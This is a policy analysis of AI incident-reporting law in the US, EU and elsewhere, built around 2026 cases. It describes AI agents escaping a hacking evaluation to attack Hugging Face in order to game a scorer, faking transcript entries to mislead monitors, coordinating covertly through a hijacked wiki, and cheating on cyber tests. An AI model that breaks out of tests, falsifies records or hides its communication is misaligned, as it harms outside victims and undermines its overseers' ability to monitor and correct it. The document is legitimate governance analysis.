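| EU code of practice | Five days, if the code applies to the models | Five days, if the agents caused a serious breach | Five days, if a breach by a customer counts |
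| US securities rule | No, because Hugging Face was privately held | No | Listed victims, if the damage was material |
| CIRCIA | Only if Hugging Face is a covered operator | Unlikely | Covered victims |
| NIS2 and DORA | NIS2, if Hugging Face provides a covered service | Unlikely | Covered victims |
| GDPR | If the intrusion put personal data at risk | Same | Each victim that held such data |

The Hugging Face incident could qualify in California only through the deception category, since nobody died or was injured and no one has reported damage near $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break that category into three elements. The models may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen information to complete its evaluation, or they may simply have used every means available. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because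 the test was meant to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because most improvements in a model make its actions more consequential and the harm here was far from a mass casualty.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the August investigations strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive. METR found that the agents expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes were small and obvious, but faking a record is much closer to deceiving a monitor than taking a forbidden route is.

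California still didn't treat the incident as reportable, saying that it did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is probably the more natural reading of the law, but it depends heavily on the words "materially increased", which the statute doesn't define. If hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack without their developer noticing, a reasonable official could decide that they have demonstrated a material increase.

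The RubyGems case depends on disputed facts. In September 2026, outside security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports OpenAI's reply that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. OpenAI could not confirm the alleged exploitation attempts. If the researchers are right about the agents, at least part of the incident was model-initiated.

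A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv takes this as a sign that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI may have read the term more broadly in another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the filing, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed a report on the wiki.

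TNW's account is more specific because it names the official who confirmed the filing, but neither account fully settles whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. If it did, a narrow reading of the law can't easily explain its silence on RubyGems, since nobody has shown that the wiki incident caused measurable harm. OpenAI may have believed that its agents attacked nothing on RubyGems.

GTG-1002 shows how little these duties cover when outsiders misuse a model. People chose the strategy and directed the final download, so the attack may have had what California calls "meaningful human oversight". The deception category doesn't fit either, because it requires the model to deceive its developer, and here Anthropic's customers did the deceiving. Anthropic published its account of the campaign in November 2025, before any of the state duties had begun. A company that discovered the same campaign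 today could probably decline to report it to any of the three states without breaking these laws. Each of the roughly thirty targets would have to check its own duties, and a victim in one country might report an attack that a victim in another did not.

The timing of a report also matters. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on 20 July. If every deadline had run from that day, reports would have been due in New York and Illinois by 23 July, in the EU by 25 July and in California by 4 August. OpenAI didn't correct its misleading description of the main attacking model until 28 July, so an early report would probably have repeated the error. That is acceptable if the developer later corrects it, but the three states allow corrections but don't require them. It would be sensible for a developer to send a short first report on time, mark what is uncertain, and give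 every authority the same dated updates.

### Did EU law require OpenAI to report?

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't show that the AI Act required one. Hennis (2026) makes this point about the German wiki in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, and the same reasoning applies to Hugging Face. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company loses less by reporting a doubtful case.

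The argument that OpenAI had no duty to report starts from the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, combines them. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack, so on this reading Article 55 didn't apply to the model when it broke in. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because the law's drafters had finished products in mind.

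A separate exemption leads to the same result. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although MLex (2026) notes that this exemption excludes real-world testing. OpenAI meant to test its models in isolation, but they ended up on real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape. But it would be odd for a developer to have more duties if it planned a careful trial on real systems than if its models reached them by accident.

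In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, October 2026), Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), Andrš argues more generally that companies can't assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

The Act's text gives this side some support. One of its recitals, which help courts interpret the Act, treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own product and offers that product to others. The recital exempts purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. That exemption may not cover a model that helps a company build its next product, or one that breaks into a platform holding other people's data.

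A simpler argument for reporting the incident depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described only the other, a research model, as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its part in the attack could make the incident reportable whatever the research model's status. A future attack of the same kind by the research model alone could fall outside the reporting duty in Article 55, because no released model would be involved.

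Even then, someone would have to show that the incident was serious. Running code on Hugging Face's live platform and downloading private code is an obvious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. It is harder to say whether it is also "serious harm to property" under the Act, because the Act doesn't explain how to value copied code or a compromised server that its owner can rebuild.

On balance, the case for a duty to report seems somewhat stronger, mainly because a second model took part, but it is still disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the incidents had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had by then asked both companies for more information because it judged the documents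 they had volunteered insufficient. A developer in the same position shouldn't wait for a court to decide, because reporting an exempt incident takes only some staff time, while failing to report one that isn't exempt could cost 3% of turnover.

### Where the definitions fall short

The American state laws clearly cover unreleased models. They apply to anyone who has begun to train a frontier model, and their reporting forms include questions about internal use. But most of their incident categories require deaths, injuries or enormous losses. The EU's harm threshold is much lower, but its rules may not cover a model before release. The Hugging Face incident was moderately harmful and led by an unreleased model, so it was not clearly reportable under either set of laws.

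No state law requires a report on a near miss, an event that could have caused a disaster but didn't, unless the model deceived its developer. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried and failed to get malicious code into an open-source project. It was deceiving the project's maintainer, not its own developer, so the case falls outside all four categories. Hennis points out that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses. Under the code of practice, signatories must consider them in their risk assessments but don't have to report each one.

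High thresholds have a reasonable purpose, since agencies have few people who can judge these cases and many minor reports could hide an important one. Arnold and Llerena reply that the existing duties require so little that they could easily cover more events, with the narrow definitions kept for more demanding disclosures. They would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident. But deciding what is unexpected also requires judgement, and a company can always say it expected what happened. A clearer trigger would be any unauthorised access by a developer's model to an outside organisation's systems, whatever the damage.

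A developer can't tell whether its model "deceived" it, or demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, until it has done much of the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena think this order is backwards. The OpenAI case supports their view, since the best evidence of deception came out more than a month after the attack. Even a report that arrives on time may contain little information. Arnold and Llerena list questions missing from the states' forms, including how well the developer had secured the test environment, what prompts and incentives the models had, which safeguards were off, and how long detection took. A risk analyst at another company would need those answers to decide whether that company's models might do the same.

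The testing exclusion in the state laws covers only evaluations designed to bring out this kind of deception. It is easy to defend because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests. The EU's exemption is much broader and covers the period when developers most often run their strongest models with safeguards off. A better rule would distinguish what happens inside a test from what the model does to outsiders, since the people at Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any research.

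The state laws barely address misuse by outsiders, and the EU's position on it is unclear. The EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems suggests that indirect harm and foreseeable misuse count, and hacking with a coding agent is among the easiest kinds of misuse to foresee. But an AI company may never learn whether serious harm followed, so it may not be able to tell whether a reporting duty that depends on harm applies.

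A reporting trigger based on what the model did would work better here. Of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study, 54 had used Claude for lateral movement. Reporting only those would mean about one report a week, compared with about 16 a week for all 832. An agency could manage that number, and the reports would cover the activity that best distinguished dangerous attackers in that study.

Every reporting deadline for developers starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, but outside researchers, not OpenAI, exposed both the wiki and RubyGems incidents. TNW sees an obvious weakness in a system that relies on the provider to notice first. The weakness is made worse because a company that searches its transcripts takes on reporting duties that a less careful rival avoids. Anthropic found its first three intrusions through a search that no reporting law had required. Unless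 developers must also search their records, the most careful ones will tend to report the most incidents.

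## What governments do with incident evidence

An official who receives a developer's incident report has to decide how urgent it is, what is missing and who else should know. The official's agency may later publish something, open a case against the developer or ask for new rules. In California, the official starts with a form that has four fields, so most of the work is gathering the information the form leaves out.

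### Triage and follow-up questions

Triage means sorting reports by how soon they need action. Ranking them only by damage could overlook incidents that are nearly harmless but very informative. On the German wiki, for example, OpenAI's agents did no proven harm, but they coordinated without approval, as did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An agency could therefore judge separately how urgently someone needs help and how much the report could change what other developers do.

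| Case | Who needs help at once | What to ask the developer next | Who else may have the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's malicious package on PyPI | Owners of the 15 systems that ran it | Which credentials the code took, and who built the test | Other customers of the same testing firm |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and the makers of the software with newly found flaws | What instructions the agents had, and which safeguards were off | Developers that run similar hacking tests |
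| The German wiki | Probably nobody | When staff first noticed, and whether agents shared ways of getting around controls | Developers that run many agents at once |
| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign | About thirty targets in several countries | When each intrusion happened, and from which addresses | AI companies where the group may hold other accounts |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices about triage will affect for years how the state manages AI risks. The title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53. Under the "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

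A four-field report gives an official little to check, and the developer doesn't have to amend it, so the state may depend on goodwill for further answers. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They know the system well, but they aren't all disinterested, since one now works at the state office that receives the reports and another works at Anthropic.

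Officials can also compare a developer's account with other people's records, such as a victim's logs. Employees are another source, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Sharing and publication

A cyber agency and an AI regulator need different parts of an incident report. The cyber agency has to warn potential victims, so it needs the entry point, the software flaw, the stolen credentials and the addresses the attacker used. The regulator has to judge the developer, so it needs the model version, the instructions, the safeguards and the test set-up. A report with a separate technical part would let officials pass on the urgent facts without sending trade secrets. SB 53 allows California to share reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't require it to.

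Governments can publish some evidence quickly. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, it could report, without naming a victim, that attackers were using known weaknesses. Organisations can respond by fixing known weaknesses sooner, whichever model the attackers used.

California's anonymised yearly summaries begin in 2027. An incident from early in the year might not appear until the next summary, by which time its developer may have replaced the model. Combining incidents also removes the order of events, which other developers need to see whether the same thing could happen to them. The summaries may help legislators who want to know how often the law applies, but a confidential notice within days would be more useful to developers.

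### The EU AI Office's requests

The EU has gone furthest in following up on incidents. On 31 July 2026, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters) that the European Commission was discussing the summer's intrusions with both companies. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Its officials can also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

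The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, says he thinks their label, "Simple request for information", understated what they were. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which include incident reporting.

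In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had requested information on how developers keep people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she added in October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The requests went only to some providers and, as Virkkunen described them, concerned general practices more than particular incidents.

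Companies have to answer. If one ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company if it still doesn't reply.

In October, the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches themselves and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there was no public sign of a formal case or a fine.

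By then, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had paused and restarted some of its training twice in that time. A legal case at this pace may establish who broke the rules, but other developers need to check their own test environments before it ends.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on that basis wouldn't depend on whether either company had filed its reports properly, but it would still have to overcome the Act's disputed exemption for research.

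Besides the requests, the Commission put public pressure on developers in early September, urging them to take incident reporting seriously. Euractiv reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The Commission's warning may have contributed to OpenAI's announcement, but current and former employees of AI companies were also voicing concerns at the time.

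Even with complete answers, the EU AI Office would partly have to judge companies by the companies' own definitions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She proposes a public list of the types of choice involved, so that providers disclose what they chose without having to choose a particular way. One such choice was Anthropic's decision to search only some of its transcripts at first, which led it to miss an incident. A regulator who had seen that decision in writing might have questioned it. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

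### Proposed American rules

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass" an outside organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

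SB 53 already applies to models in training, so the new definition would matter more than the wider timing. It would cover the Hugging Face attack and, because of the word "could", probably some failed attempts too. It would probably not cover the German wiki incident, since no one has reported that the agents took confidential information. It would not cover GTG-1002, because the attackers were customers using a released model. OpenAI had also just extended its own monitoring, so the rule would burden it less than it would a competitor that had not.

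Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, had earlier proposed a wider rule in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. That wording might have covered the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers would still have argued over whether the risk had increased, as they do under SB 53.

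OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left almost no time for an amendment in 2026. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed fuller incident reporting among the things California had to achieve.

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would have to report these events:

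- ten or more deaths
- $100 million in damage
- a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control.

The damage threshold is a tenth of California's, and the last three events don't require any damage. However, the duty applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but it began in such testing. Arguably, the test ended when the agents entered somebody else's servers, and the sponsors could improve the bill by making that explicit. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack, so the gap may be accidental. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

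The White House has acted on AI incidents without waiting for a law. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

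The process was still a plan in early November, according to Hoefer. At the end of that month, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated that companies still decided how, when and what to report. Choosing a defence official may make it easier to share sensitive details, but it may also discourage foreign victims from contributing, because the department has military uses for the information.

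### The channel between the US and China

An escaped model can attack organisations in another country, and that country's government may think the attack was deliberate. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

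Such a channel would be most useful for model-initiated incidents. Hugging Face did not learn who was responsible for its intrusion until four days after disclosing it. If the victim had been a Chinese infrastructure company, that uncertainty could have been dangerous, and a quick message that the attack was an accident might have reduced the danger. The channel is much less promising for state espionage, since a government that runs a campaign like GTG-1002 is very unlikely to report it.

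### Aviation's separation of learning from punishment

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates why planes crash and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone. A separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets the rules and penalises those who break them. By law, nobody can use the board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although its factual records are available. People can therefore help the investigators with less fear that the final report will be used against them in court.

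Near misses in US aviation go to a third body, NASA. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before they share anything, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for this protection.

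In a similar case, an OpenAI team noticed warning signs in late May 2026, about six weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. A protected report to an outside body could have prompted questions, though nobody can know whether anyone would have acted on it in time.

AI incidents can be harder to detect and investigate than plane crashes, which leave wreckage that investigators can collect themselves. When a model breaks into a server, its developer holds nearly all the evidence and may be the only one who knows it happened. An AI accident board would therefore need a legal right to read transcripts and run the model.

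### Choosing a design

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that proposals for AI incident reporting conflict in both their designs and their goals. Part of the conflict comes from using one system both to punish developers and to learn from them. One option, based on aviation, is to give these jobs to different bodies.

A regulator can compel a company to answer questions, but the company's lawyers will check the answers for signs of liability. An independent investigator may get franker answers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's system doesn't require an independent outside investigation, and that voluntary investigations so far were too limited to answer some important questions. METR, for example, had restricted access at OpenAI. The best arrangement is probably for an independent board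 with legal powers to investigate the few worst incidents, while regulators remain free to gather their own evidence of violations.

Whether reports should be public depends on what is in them. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Publishing the details before a patch was ready would have helped attackers, and OpenAI named neither the flaw nor the company. But attackers gain very little from learning the date, the model's developer and the number of outside systems the model reached. An agency could publish those facts immediately and the technical details once the flaw is patched. Keeping reports entirely confidential would be a mistake, because the public has learned of recent incidents only from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers.

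The main practical question about reporting near misses is how many reports there would be. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14%. Attacking a system other than the intended target was among the most common forms of cheating. If the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July had the same rates, a duty to report every attempt would have produced between 11,000 and 20,000 reports from one company, most of them with much the same content.

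Mandatory reporting of near misses should therefore be narrow. It could cover cases where a model got past the last barrier between a test and the outside world, even if it did no damage. Developers could report the rest voluntarily, in batches, with the kind of protection that pilots have when they report incidents.

### Legal exposure and the incentive not to look

The argument for wider reporting is that developers can learn from one another's accidents. In one case, one firm's mistake put several companies' models in a position to attack the same real domain, and a prompt report from any of them could have led the rest to check. But nobody had noticed the problem, so a reporting duty alone would not have helped. Wider reporting can even give developers a reason not to search their records.

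Companies have good reason to fear that an incident report may be used against them in court. In September 2026 a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the case has no merit. Whatever the outcome, a detailed account of what went wrong helps claimants, so a company's lawyers will advise it to write less.

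A hypothetical example shows why a developer might choose not to search for past incidents. The developer suspects that its old transcripts contain four unreported incidents. A search would cost $2 million, and each incident it reported would cost another $5 million in legal fees and lost business. Finding and reporting all four would therefore cost $22 million. If the developer doesn't search, each incident has a 10% chance of becoming public anyway, at a cost of $20 million, so the expected cost of not searching is $8 million.

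A government could change this result in two ways. If protection from penalties cut the cost of each self-reported incident to $1 million, searching would cost $6 million and become the cheaper choice. Or, if the chance of exposure rose from 10% to 30%, not searching would cost $24 million. The AI Office has taken a step towards raising that chance by opening the complaint and whistleblower tools that Mätzler describes. Requiring a minimum search would be more direct, but an agency would have to specify how thorough it must be.

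Protection from penalties for those who report incidents should have limits. Pilots, for example, lose it when they cause an accident or commit a crime. A reasonable rule for AI developers would waive or reduce fines for incidents they find and report themselves, but victims would keep their right to compensation even if the developer reported promptly.
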